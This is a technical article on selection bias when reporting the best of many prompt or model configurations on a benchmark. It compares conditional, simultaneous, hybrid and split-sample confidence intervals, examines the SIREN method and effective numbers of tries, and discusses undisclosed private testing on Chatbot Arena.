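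The same formula gives a corrected score. Andrews and colleagues take the μ for which the chance of scoring at least 62% is one half. If the errors are independent, this μ is 59.9%. The estimate is median-unbiased, meaning that, whichever configuration wins, it is too high half the time and too low half the time. They prove that no other estimator with this property has a lower expected error. But when the configurations are nearly tied, this estimate's typical error can be larger than the uncorrected score's.

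### Simultaneous intervals

The simplest simultaneous interval uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the configurations. With 50 configurations, each interval may miss 0.1% of the time, so it extends 3.29 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. In the running example, that is a margin of 7.2 points instead of 4.3. The margin grows slowly with the number of configurations, from 6.1 points for 10 to 7.6 for 100 and 8.9 for 1,000.

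The Bonferroni correction is valid for any pattern of correlation, so its interval is wider than necessary when configurations are similar. A bootstrap can take the similarity into account. In each resample, the evaluator subtracts each configuration's full-benchmark score from its resampled score, divides by the standard error and records the largest absolute value across configurations. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.29. For 50 configurations, the new multiplier is about 2.8 at r = 0.8, which gives a margin of ±6.2 points, and about 2.4 at r = 0.95, which gives ±5.3 points.

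Ties don't distort this maximum-statistic interval as they do a re-selection bootstrap, because the evaluator compares each configuration only with its own score, which removes the chance gaps between configurations' scores.

The simultaneous interval around the highest observed score also covers the highest true score among the candidates. If no observed score is off by more than 7.2 points, the highest observed score is within 7.2 points of the highest true score. A risk assessor can therefore use the upper end of this interval as a limit on what the best of the tried configurations can do, without knowing which one it is.

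### Combining the two

Selection-conditional intervals work well when one configuration is far ahead, and simultaneous intervals work better when several are close. Andrews and colleagues found that, with independent errors, the conditional interval was typically the shorter of the two once the best candidate's true lead exceeded four standard errors. In the running example, that would be a lead of nearly 9 points.

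Their hybrid interval limits the damage from near-ties. It starts from a 99.5% simultaneous interval, which they call a projection interval. It then repeats the truncated-normal calculation, but also assumes that this wide interval contains the true score. Because that assumption is wrong up to 0.5% of the time, the second step aims for a miss rate of about 4.5%, which keeps the total at 5% or less. For the scores of 62% and 61% with independent errors, the four intervals are:

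| Method | 95% interval | Length in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-winner | 58.1% to 65.9% | 7.8 |
| Selection-conditional | 47.0% to 65.6% | 18.6 |
| Projection | 57.5% to 66.5% | 8.9 |
| Hybrid | 56.0% to 65.7% | 9.7 |

The hybrid interval is never longer than the 99.5% projection interval. When one configuration is far ahead, the hybrid interval extends about 2.00 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so the protection adds very little length.

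Andrews and colleagues applied all four methods to a fundraising experiment in which a charity sent 50,083 people either a standard letter or one of 36 variants that offered to match donations on different terms. The best variant raised an average of $1.52 per person and the runner-up raised $1.51. The ordinary interval for the winner ran from $0.83 to $2.20 and the projection interval from $0.40 to $2.63. The conditional interval ran from −$47.66 to $1.42, with a median-unbiased estimate of −$7.49, although a donation can't be negative. The hybrid interval ran from $0.19 to $1.47.

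They also simulated the experiment by resampling its data. The uncorrected estimate was too high almost every time, and the corrections removed most of that bias. But the median size of the error barely changed. It was 61 cents without correction, 65 cents for the median-unbiased estimate and 64 cents for the hybrid one. An evaluator should therefore expect a corrected score to be less biased, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

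### Ignoring configurations that had no chance

Bonferroni divides the permitted error equally among all configurations, however far behind the winner they scored. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a "zoom correction" that gives most of the permitted error to configurations near the top. The version that needs no knowledge of correlations uses a step-down procedure, which starts with the worst scorer and drops it from the count if it is far enough behind. Dropping it uses up a small part of the permitted error, and the procedure then checks the next worst. If the winner is far ahead of the rest, the result approaches the ordinary interval.

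The lower end of the step-down interval improves on Bonferroni only if some configuration trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni half-width. With 50 configurations and 500 items, that gap is about 29 points. If 40 of the 50 trail by 35 points, the lower half-width falls from 7.2 points to about 6.2, close to the Bonferroni half-width for ten configurations. Fifty rewordings of a sensible prompt would rarely be so spread out, so the step-down interval would usually be the same as the plain Bonferroni interval. With 5,000 items, the required gap is 9 points, which is more realistic for a search over different scaffolds.

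Zrnic and Fithian tried the method on the top image classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the top language model in Chatbot Arena. The method gave narrower intervals than Bonferroni in all four comparisons. The candidates were entire models, which differed from each other much more than prompts for one model do.

Rink and Brannath's method, from *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, gives only a lower bound. It works from saved predictions in two steps:

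1. Resample the items and convert each configuration's resampled score to a rank between 0 and 1 among that configuration's own resampled scores. The highest rank in each resample shows how extreme the luckiest configuration was, and the 95th percentile of these maxima sets the threshold for the winner.
2. Reweight the items, giving less weight to those the winner got right, until the winner's observed score would only just reach that threshold by luck. The winner's weighted score is the lower bound.

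The first step serves the same purpose as the maximum statistic. The second step, called bootstrap tilting, estimates how much luck there would be if the true score were at the lower bound. This matters for scores near 100%, where variability changes quickly with the true score. Tilting fails if the winner gets every item right, because no reweighting can then lower its score. Rink and Brannath suggest using an exact binomial bound in that case.

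They illustrated the method with models that classify breast tumours, tested on 175 cases. Six models each had an accuracy of 96.0%, and the method gave a lower bound of 92.8%. Tilting with an adjustment that treats the models as independent gave 91.3%. The bound for a single model chosen beforehand was 92.9%, so trying six very similar models lowered it by only 0.1 points. In their simulations, with 50 to 150 test cases, the method had the most reliable coverage of the seven they compared. It did much worse on the 50-case datasets in the comparison by Paraschakis and colleagues, so it is safer on benchmarks with several hundred items.

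### Does the guarantee need to hold for each winner?

Simultaneous and hybrid intervals have 95% coverage on average over repeated searches, but their coverage can be lower when a weaker configuration wins. Neufeld and colleagues measured this in their contest with one candidate truly four standard errors ahead. A 90% Bonferroni interval covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall and 100% of the time when the best candidate won. In the about 9% of contests that another candidate won, coverage was 81%.

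They conclude that evaluators should usually aim for coverage that holds for each possible winner. Otherwise a decision-maker who picks the wrong option is also more likely to be misled about how good it is. They accept that others may disagree, and that the conditional guarantee can be demanding enough to make the interval nearly uninformative.

The objection to simultaneous intervals is weaker for benchmark prompts than this example suggests. Coverage drops sharply only when the winner is much worse than the best candidate, which can't happen if all 50 prompts have true scores within a point or two of each other. A conditional guarantee is more valuable in a search over scaffolds with large true differences, where the conditional interval is also more likely to be short.

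Neufeld and colleagues show that many conditional methods have the same two steps. The analyst makes a choice using some of the information in the data, then calculates an interval that takes that choice as given. The more information the choice uses, the less remains for the interval. Picking the top scorer uses a lot of information when the top scores are close, so adding some randomness to the choice can leave more for the interval.

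Bakshi, Gao and colleagues do this in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. Their method can select several winners, but with one winner it picks configuration j with probability proportional to

exp(m_j / (τσ))

where m_j is its observed score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores across configurations, and τ controls the randomness. Setting τ = q/ln K, for K configurations, guarantees that the chosen configuration's observed score is on average no more than qσ below the top score. For 50 tied configurations in the running example with r = 0.8, σ is about 1 point, so q = 1 limits the average loss in observed score to about a point.

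The interval then uses a smooth weight instead of a sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. A configuration just behind the leader could also have won, so a near-tie no longer produces an extremely long interval. In simulations that selected the top three candidates, conditional intervals without randomisation were between 19% and 453% longer than those with it. Bakshi and colleagues also found that their intervals were at most as long as those from the zoom correction, despite having a stronger guarantee. None of their four designs was a score matrix in which every candidate answers the same items, so these figures may not apply to benchmarks.

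The evaluator has to use the randomness when choosing which configuration to report. Adding it after picking the top scorer doesn't work, and redrawing until a favourite comes up loses the guarantee. An evaluator could prevent redrawing by publishing the random seed before running the search.

### Comparison with the re-selection bootstrap

The table compares the methods for 50 tied configurations in the running example, with r = 0.8. The winner typically leads the runner-up by about 0.3 points, and its true score is on average 2.2 points below its observed score. The last two columns show how many points each 95% interval extends from the winner's observed score.

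| Method | What it covers | What it needs | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-selection bootstrap, out-of-bag | Search average | Full score matrix | about 8 | about 3 |
| Selection-conditional | Winner's true score, whichever configuration wins | All scores and their correlations | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| Hybrid | Winner's true score, on average over searches | All scores and their correlations | 7.7 | 4.2 |
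| Maximum-statistic | Winner's and best candidate's true scores | Full score matrix | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Bonferroni | Winner's and best candidate's true scores | Winner's score and the number tried | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Apart from the conditional interval, the methods that use correlations produce intervals of about the same length, between 11 and 12.5 points, so their guarantees are a better reason to choose one than their widths. The hybrid and re-selection intervals extend further down than up, which reflects the direction of the bias. A simultaneous interval is symmetric, so much of its upper half is unnecessary for the winner, although a risk assessor may want it.

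The differences are larger when one configuration is far ahead. The conditional interval then shrinks to the ordinary length of 8.6 points, and the hybrid to 8.8. The maximum-statistic interval stays at about 12.3 because its width doesn't depend on which configuration leads. The out-of-bag interval stays at about 11.2 because it uses only 184 items to score each winner.

The hybrid interval is the best general choice of the five for a single deployed configuration, if the evaluator has the full score matrix and the scores are roughly normal. Bonferroni is useful when the evaluator has kept only the winner's results and a count of the configurations tried. The re-selection bootstrap is the natural method for describing a tuning procedure that other people will run.

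None of these methods corrects for an adaptive search. Simultaneous intervals assume that the list of configurations was fixed before anyone saw the results, so dividing the error rate by 50 is not enough if the evaluator wrote prompt 50 after studying the failures of prompt 49. A conditional interval needs an exact description of the rule that produced the winner, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that informal, unrecorded exploration leaves the analyst without one.

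### Is the winner really the best?

An evaluator can estimate the winner's true score quite precisely without knowing whether the winner is the best candidate. If 50 prompts have nearly equal true scores, adding test items will narrow the interval for the winner's score long before the evaluator can tell which prompt is best.

We can answer this second question with a method called "multiple comparisons with the best". It produces a set of configurations that contains the truly best one at least 95% of the time. A configuration stays in the set unless another beats it by more than luck could plausibly explain, after allowing for the number of configurations compared.

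The comparisons use the same items, so luck common to both configurations cancels. In the running example with 50 configurations and r = 0.8, the set contains every configuration within about 4 points of the top score. If the configurations were independent, it would contain every configuration within about 9 points. Checking whether separate Bonferroni intervals overlap would be much cruder, because two intervals overlap unless their scores are more than 14 points apart.

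*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applies this method, with a bootstrap that resamples items, to data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The top scorer was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models. Leaderboard operators could publish such sets now, because the method requires only each model's score on each item.

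A low chance of having found the best model isn't necessarily a serious problem. If the top 20 models are truly within half a point of each other, the winner usually won't be the best, but a user who picks it loses at most half a point. The size of the set is much better evidence of how little the ranking at the top means than of how good the winner is.

Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction also gives a set of possible best candidates. On Chatbot Arena, at 90% confidence, it left six models that could have the highest win rate, compared with nine under Bonferroni. For Bradley–Terry scores, which estimate a model's strength from the results of pairwise comparisons, it left one model, compared with two under Bonferroni.

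A simpler summary is how often each configuration ranks first across bootstrap resamples, but this is easy to misread as the probability that it is the best. Suppose two independent configurations in the running example have equal true scores and one happens to score 3 points higher. That one will rank first in about 83% of ordinary 500-item resamples, even though it is no better. Xu and colleagues summarise leaderboard rankings over resamples that can contain fewer items than the benchmark. With 50 items per resample, the 83% in this example falls to about 62%.

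The answer also depends on what counts as a fresh test. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that model rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, varied substantially from one subject to another. To claim that a model is the best on new subjects, the evaluator therefore has to resample whole subjects when building the set, which will usually leave more models in it.

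## Can separate items for choosing and scoring replace the correction?

The intervals described so far all assume a fixed list of configurations, so they don't work for an evaluator who rewrites prompts after studying failures. The evaluator can avoid that assumption by setting some items aside, searching on the others in any way, and scoring only the winner on the items set aside. Those items had no influence on the choice, so an ordinary interval has its usual coverage of about 95%.

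Neufeld and colleagues point out that when separate items are used for choosing and scoring, the search can be informal and adaptive, and that the interval keeps its coverage for each possible winner, as a selection-conditional interval does.

### The cost of a single split

In the running example, a 50/50 split leaves 250 items for scoring. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points, and the 95% interval widens from ±4.3 to ±6.1 points.

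Splitting the items gives a margin of 6.1 points, which is no worse than most of the alternatives. For 50 configurations with a correlation of 0.8, the maximum-statistic margin is 6.2 points and the Bonferroni margin is 7.2. The split's margin doesn't depend on how many configurations the evaluator tried, while Bonferroni's grows with that number and reaches 6.1 points at about ten. Splitting therefore gives a shorter interval than Bonferroni when the evaluator tried more than about ten configurations.

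Splitting the items also makes the choice noisier. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) describes an "inference-prediction tradeoff" in which splitting makes the interval more accurate and robust but may lead to a worse selection. The table shows this tradeoff for the three configurations with true accuracies of 62%, 60% and 58%.

| Items for choosing | Items for scoring | Average true score of the winner | Margin of the 95% interval |
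|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 60.7% | ±4.8 points |
| 250 | 250 | 61.0% | ±6.1 points |
| 400 | 100 | 61.2% | ±9.6 points |

Choosing on all 500 items would give an average of 61.3%, so choosing on even the smallest set lowers the average by only 0.6 points. An evaluator who mainly wants a precise score should therefore use most of the items for scoring. The interval applies only to the configuration chosen before scoring, and picking again on all 500 items afterwards may select a different one.

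Splitting also wastes information. If a configuration wins by 15 points on the first half of the items, most of its results there weren't needed to choose it and could have helped estimate its true score. Neufeld and colleagues note that a split discards this information, whereas a full conditional method uses it.

The result also depends on which items land in which half. Suppose two evaluators split the same 500 items at random and both choose the same configuration. Their reported scores will typically differ by about 3 points. An evaluator who tries several splits and reports the highest score reintroduces selection bias.

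### Averaging over repeated splits

The obvious remedy is to split the items many times and average the held-out scores. Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* on a set of programming problems, with 64 tasks for reporting. The average absolute difference between a single split's score and their reference score was about 4.2 points. Averaging ten splits reduced it to 1.9.

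Different splits can have different winners, so the average no longer describes one configuration. It estimates the search average for a search that uses half of the items to choose a configuration.

It is also harder to calculate an interval for the average. The natural approach is to treat the ten scores as ten independent measurements and divide their standard deviation by √10. But the splits reuse the same items, so their errors are correlated. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, use a formula from Nadeau and Bengio for the variance of an average over R splits:

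variance = σ²/R + (1 − 1/R) × τ

Here σ² is the variance of one split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. As the number of splits grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches τ, which reflects the limited number of items.

For one fixed configuration in the running example, σ is 3.1 points and √τ, the ordinary standard error on 500 items, is 2.2 points. The average of ten half-splits has a standard error of 2.3. But dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10 gives about 0.7, because the scores differ only through the random splitting. The resulting 95% interval contains the true score only about half the time. With 100 splits, it contains the true score about 16% of the time, because the interval keeps shrinking while the estimate hardly improves.

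A better formula for the spread between splits would not fully solve this. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) reports that Bengio and Grandvalet proved that the variance of a cross-validation estimate has no unbiased estimator. Approximate methods can still work well in large samples, but they have to account for how each item affects the average.

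*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) treats each observation as having two roles, since it affects the result both when it tests a model and when it helps build one. The paper divides the variance into sampling variance, which comes from the data, and split noise, which comes from the random splitting. At a fixed training size, repeating the splits reduces only the split noise.

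Their results also favour splits that test every observation equally often. Swapping the two halves does this, as in Berman and colleagues' cross-fitting. For a single fixed configuration, the average of the two half-scores is its score on all 500 items, so one swap removes all the split noise, while ten independent random splits still leave a little.

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) proves that averages over splits are approximately normal in large samples for a wide class of models. The proof requires the trained model to converge as the data grow. A choice between two tied configurations does not converge, because either can win however many items there are. Fava also warns that ordinary normal intervals may contain the true value too rarely when comparing two models, and develops a separate method for that case.

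### How SIREN works

Xu, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN, which combines separate items, repeated splits and a smooth form of choice. It works as follows:

1. A tuner searches on its own items and returns a shortlist of configurations, which then stays fixed.
2. The evaluator runs the whole shortlist on a separate pool of items.
3. The evaluator splits the pool at random into a choosing half and a scoring half.
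4. Each configuration gets a weight based on its score on the choosing half.
5. The weights multiply the configurations' scores on the other half, and the sum is the result for that split.
6. The evaluator repeats steps 3 to 5, typically ten times, and averages the results.

The weights come from a function called softmax. If s_k is the score of configuration k on the choosing half, written as a fraction, its weight is

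q_k = exp(s_k/T) / Σ exp(s_j/T)

where the sum runs over the shortlist. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers (it is unrelated to the randomness of the model's answers). At a very low temperature, the top scorer gets almost all the weight. At a high one, the weights are nearly equal.

Each item affects the estimate in two ways. In a scoring half, it changes the scores that go into the average. In a choosing half, it shifts weight towards the configurations that got it right, which raises the estimate if those configurations also have the higher held-out scores. With two configurations, the second effect is proportional to

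q₁q₂(t₁ − t₂)/T

where t₁ and t₂ are their held-out scores. SIREN adds up both effects for each item over all the splits.

The interval comes from a multiplier bootstrap. For each item, the computer draws a random number from a standard normal distribution and multiplies the item's centred contribution by it, then adds up the products. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the spread of the sums, after scaling, shows how much the estimate would vary with a new pool of items. This step does not rerun the model, the search or the splits.

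In simulations with between 100 and 2,000 items and shortlists of two to ten, coverage was between 93.9% and 95.9%. A bootstrap that resampled the items and repeated all the splits gave intervals of almost exactly the same width but took about 37 times as long. Increasing the number of splits from one to five made the intervals 22% narrower, but going from five to ten narrowed them by only another 4%.

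### Coverage near ties

The smooth weights avoid the abrupt changes of a hard choice, which gives all the weight to the top scorer. A small change in the items usually doesn't change the winner, so a formula based on small changes adds no uncertainty for the choice. But when two configurations have close scores, a small change can switch the winner.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues simulated two configurations on 500 items, with a temperature of 0.1 for the smooth choice. They varied the gap between the configurations and checked each method against its own target. Coverage for the hard choice fell to 89.8% at gaps equivalent to about 4 to 6 points of accuracy, while coverage for the smooth choice stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

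The hard choice did fairly well at an exact tie, with 93.6% coverage, because picking the wrong configuration then makes no difference. It also did well at large gaps, where the winner rarely changed. At intermediate gaps, the formula underestimated the standard deviation by up to 15%. This flaw is modest compared with ignoring selection altogether, which can bring coverage below 50%, as it did with 50 tied configurations in the simulation described earlier.

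### The MMLU-Pro experiments

Xu, Zhang and colleagues then applied SIREN to the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They used eleven small open-weight models and four search budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. The two tuners were random search and DSPy, software that automatically improves prompts and the examples in them.

Each tuner used 100 items and returned a shortlist, with ten configurations from random search and six from DSPy. The separate pool had 1,251 items for mathematics and 1,101 for law. SIREN used ten splits and a temperature of 1.

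The experiment compared SIREN with three methods that use a hard choice of configuration: the highest score on the whole pool, a single split, and an average of ten splits. The reference for all four methods was the average result of SIREN's weighting rule over 100,000 random splits of the same score table. The table shows each method's average difference from this reference in percentage points.

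| Method | Mathematics, random search | Mathematics, DSPy | Law, random search | Law, DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | +3.06 | +1.43 | +1.90 | +1.01 |
| Single split | +1.48 | −0.37 | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Average of ten splits | +2.25 | +0.67 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| SIREN | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN also correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 167 of the 176 combinations, compared with the 109 given earlier for the highest score.

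Luck in choosing cannot inflate a held-out score. Selection bias therefore can't explain why the ten-split average was 2.25 points too high for mathematics with random search, although these results seem to show that SIREN removes a large bias that held-out scoring leaves behind.

### A different target

The temperature explains this. If two configurations score 0.40 and 0.30, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 52% and 48%. SIREN's target is then about 35.2%, almost the same as their unweighted average of 35%. Someone who deploys the better configuration will get 40%, but measured against SIREN's target, nearly 5 points of that would count as bias.

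With ten configurations on the shortlist, the weights are just as even. If one scores 10 points above the other nine, its weight is 10.9% instead of 10%. SIREN's estimate at this temperature therefore applies to someone who picks almost at random from the shortlist, which few people would do after running a search.

For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the highest score on the shortlist was 32.4%, the ten-split average was 32.3%, and SIREN's estimate was 21.3%. With 1,251 items, luck in choosing among ten configurations would add at most about 2 points, so most of the 11-point gap must come from weak configurations that lower the shortlist average. The model's default prompt scored 32.5%, so a user who deployed the best prompt would have lost almost nothing, even though SIREN's estimate makes tuning look very harmful.

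*SIREN*, the page that accompanies the code, reports that the highest score was above the reference in all 176 combinations and calls this "the empirical signature of selection bias." This is not good evidence of selection bias, because the highest score in a table is at least as large as any weighted average of the scores in it. The difference would be positive even if every observed score were exactly right.

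An appendix to the SIREN paper measures each method's error against a target that matches how the method chooses a configuration. When the method picks the highest score, the target is the average score of the configurations that win when the items are redrawn. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Against SIREN's target | Against its own target |
|---|---|---|
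| Highest score | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Single split | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Average of ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

By this measure, 88% of the apparent bias in the highest score came from a difference in target. SIREN's count of correct directions also fell slightly to 165, the same as for the highest score.

But 0.22 points is probably too low an estimate of selection bias. The analysis treats the observed score table as the truth, so it counts a configuration's luck on the whole pool as real ability. For tied, independent configurations, it would detect only about 29% of the bias, because the configurations that win the redraws still have about 71% of the original winner's luck.

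Treating the table as the truth also makes held-out scores look too low, by 0.66 points for a single split and 0.44 for ten. This happens because a configuration that scored above its overall average on one half of a fixed table must have scored below it on the other half.

Across the four groups, the ten-split average was 1.0 points above SIREN's reference, mainly because the two have different targets. The highest score was another 0.8 points above the ten-split average. That gap includes the selection bias and any loss from choosing on only half of the pool, so selection bias probably explains no more than roughly 0.8 of the 1.85 points.

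SIREN can still correct for selection. When all configurations have the same true score, every weighting of them has the same target, so the comparison is fair. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' simulations of that case, the highest of 50 scores was 4.0 points too high, while SIREN's error was 0.3 points. A simple split would also remove the bias here, but with a wider interval.

### Choosing a temperature

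A lower temperature brings SIREN's target closer to the performance of the best configuration. For two configurations that score 0.40 and 0.30, the target is 0.352 at a temperature of 1, 0.373 at 0.1 and 0.399 at 0.02. The better configuration gets 73% of the weight at 0.1 and over 99% at 0.02.

But lowering the temperature also makes the choice more abrupt, so the coverage problem near ties eventually returns. The simulations with good coverage used a temperature of 0.1, while the main MMLU-Pro comparisons used 1. At a temperature of 1, the weights barely change with the scores, so an item has almost no effect on the choice. For the two configurations above, that effect is multiplied by 0.025 at a temperature of 1 and by 0.20 at 0.1.

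An evaluator who uses SIREN should therefore report the temperature, the weights and the shortlist average. If the estimate is close to the shortlist average but the winner scores well above it, the estimate is weak evidence about the configuration to be deployed.

### What the frozen shortlist leaves out

SIREN's interval also treats the finished search as fixed. It does not include the uncertainty from rerunning the tuner and getting a different shortlist, although the search average for the whole tuning procedure depends on that variation.

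Xu, Zhang and colleagues checked how much this mattered for one model, Qwen3-8B, on the law questions. They ran a random search ten times, with two random seeds for each of five sets of 100 tuning items. The smooth rule from one of these searches, which they had picked in advance, scored 34.7% on a separate set of 200 items, and the configurations returned by all ten searches averaged 35.2%. The difference was −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +1.9. This is consistent with no difference, but the experiment was too small to show that the two scores agree to within one point.

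They also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation, running the complete search 20 times. SIREN's estimate was 32.7%, and the nested estimate for the chosen configurations was 32.4%. This agreement is encouraging, but the smooth and hard rules performed similarly here, unlike in the mathematics example. They may not do so when a shortlist includes some very weak configurations.

### When fresh items are enough

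SIREN needs a pool of items that the tuner has never seen. An evaluator with such a pool could instead choose the winner on the tuning items and run only that configuration on the pool, without softmax or a special bootstrap. With 1,251 items and a score near 30%, an ordinary interval would extend about 2.5 points on either side.

Choosing on only 100 tuning items is noisy, so the evaluator may want to use the pool for choosing as well. The evaluator could pick from the shortlist on half of the pool and score the winner on the other half, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. This interval would describe the one configuration the evaluator intends to deploy.

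Scoring the chosen configuration on fresh items can replace the correction if there are enough items for the precision required. At 60% accuracy, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 370 items, 3 points takes about 1,000, and 2 points takes about 2,300. These numbers don't depend on how many prompts the search tried. They are realistic for questions that a program can generate and check, but not for tasks that each take an expert days to write.

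On a benchmark of 50 items, a 50/50 split leaves 25 for scoring, which gives a margin of 19 points. Reusing all 50 items is better if there are only a few configurations or one is far ahead. With three configurations, a Bonferroni interval has a margin of about 17 points. With 50 similar configurations, the maximum-statistic interval is about as wide as the split's, and the main problem is that the benchmark has too few items.

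When items are scarce, an evaluator may be able to choose a configuration using items that are easier to get. Only the scoring items have to represent the ability the evaluator wants to measure. For example, an evaluator could tune prompts on an older public benchmark and save all 50 expert-written tasks for scoring the chosen configuration. If the older benchmark is a poor match, the evaluator may pick a weaker configuration, but the interval for that configuration's score will still be valid. The interval's margin would be about 14 points instead of 19.

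Fresh items also stop giving an unbiased score once an evaluator uses them to choose. This happens when an evaluator dislikes the first result, returns to the search and tests a new winner on the same items. If ten equally good candidates are tested this way, the highest of the ten results has the same selection bias as the best of ten configurations on any benchmark of that size. An evaluator who has already read every item while writing prompts can't get fresh items by splitting the benchmark afterwards, and needs items from outside it.

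## What if the discarded configurations are similar, or were never disclosed?

Without fresh items, the evaluator has to correct the best configuration's score. The size of the correction depends on how many configurations were discarded and how similar they were, but readers of a published score often know neither.

### The effective number of tries

The effective number of tries is the number of independent configurations that would cause as much selection bias as the similar ones actually tried. For K tied configurations with correlation r, it is the n that satisfies

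a(n) = √(1 − r) × a(K)

where a(K) is the expected maximum of K independent normal draws, as before. Fifty configurations at r = 0.8 act like about four independent ones, and 100 act like about five. At r = 0.5, 50 configurations act like 11.

An effective number that is right for the bias can be wrong for an interval, because luck shared by all the configurations adds nothing to the bias but still pushes some winning scores far from the truth. An ordinary 95% interval around the best of four independent configurations has about 90% coverage. For 50 configurations at r = 0.8, which have about the same bias, coverage is 85%, the same as for six independent ones.

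### How similar are real prompts?

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, the August 2026 preprint that measured a bias of up to 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items, also estimated that pools of 105 to 111 prompts had an effective number of only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), telling subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj) and sorting news stories by topic (AG News).

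Two estimators agreed on that range. One works backwards from the measured gap between the winner's score and its accuracy on fresh data. The other, the participation ratio, uses the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of correlations (or covariances) between prompts:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If all K prompts are uncorrelated and equally variable, the eigenvalues are equal and the ratio is K. If the prompts always succeed and fail together, only one eigenvalue is above zero and the ratio is 1.

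These effective numbers seem too small to explain the largest bias. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so a bias of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. The expected-maximum formula gives a bias that large only with about 16 independent, tied prompts. The preprint's corrections probably use an extreme-value bound instead, which is usually √(2 ln n) standard errors. For n = 3.5, this bound is 7.9 points, close to the measured bias, while the expected maximum is only 4.7 points. An effective number is therefore safe to use only in the formula it was fitted to.

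The preprint compared six ways to report the winner:

- the uncorrected score
- a split into items for choosing and items for scoring
- the extreme-value bound with the actual number of prompts
- the same bound with the effective number
- cross-fitting
- a bootstrap estimate of the bias

The bound performed better with the effective number of configurations than with the actual number on bias, mean squared error and the coverage of 90% intervals. With the effective number, it also matched or beat every other method on mean squared error. With the actual number, it overcorrected so much that the result was worse than with no correction. For 100 prompts and 100 items, the bound can be as large as 15 points. If the true bias is 4 points, subtracting 15 makes the score 11 points too low.

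The comparison may make the effective number look better than it would in practice, because one of the estimators starts from a measured gap that an evaluator with a single set of items doesn't know. An evaluator who has the full score matrix doesn't need an effective number, since a re-selection bootstrap or a maximum-statistic interval accounts for the similarity directly. The effective number is more useful when only the winner's results and a count of the tries survive, and someone has measured the similarity of comparable prompts elsewhere.

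### Machine-written and hand-written prompts

In the preprint, the effective number divided by the actual number was 0.017 to 0.041 for prompts written by a language model, and about 0.14 to 0.24 both for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases and mutations of existing ones. This ordering held on all three tasks and was the opposite of the preprint's prediction.

The participation ratio divided by group size depends on the size of the group as well as on how similar its prompts are. If every pair of prompts has a correlation of 0.8, the participation ratio is 1.5 for a group of 10 and 1.6 for a group of 80, so dividing by group size gives 0.15 and 0.02. A lower value for language models' prompts therefore doesn't by itself show that they are much more repetitive than people's.

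The groups in the preprint can't have been the same size. An effective number is never below 1, so a ratio of 0.017 requires at least 57 machine-written prompts. In a pool of at most 111, that leaves no more than 54 for the other two kinds together. Group size therefore explains at least part of the difference. A fair comparison would draw equal numbers of each kind.

### More prompts or more items?

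An evaluator with a fixed budget can test many prompts on a few items each or a few prompts on many items. The preprint found that the best split depends on how much room for improvement the task leaves. When accuracy was already close to its ceiling, it was best to spend nearly the whole budget on items. On a task with more room, testing more prompts kept helping even though the effective number stayed low.

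Near a ceiling, the prompts' true accuracies are close together, so searching among them gains little. Suppose the budget is 10,000 model runs, the prompts' true accuracies follow a bell curve with an average of 60%, and the chance errors have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows how far the winner's true accuracy would exceed the average prompt's.

| Standard deviation of true accuracies | 20 prompts on 500 items | 100 prompts on 100 items |
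|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 points | 9.2 points | 11.5 points |

In the second row, the wider search finds a better prompt but gives a worse estimate of how good that prompt is. The selection bias is 2.2 points instead of 0.4, and the standard error of a single score is 4.9 points instead of 2.2.

The preprint also tested EvoPromptGA, a genetic algorithm that breeds new prompts from successful old ones. On all three tasks, the algorithm's actual bias fell within the 90% band predicted by resampling the stored score matrices with the same numbers of prompts and items. This is mildly reassuring about adaptive searches, which can in theory inflate scores much more than a fixed list. But the bias of a single search varies a lot, so three results inside the bands can't rule out a moderate extra bias.

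### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A reader who sees only the winner can't apply any of these corrections. The best-documented case of hidden tries is on Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private models before releasing Llama 4. They counted another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. According to The Decoder, their counts for the next two companies were 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon.

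Singh and colleagues asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if the model consistently named that company. Some attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

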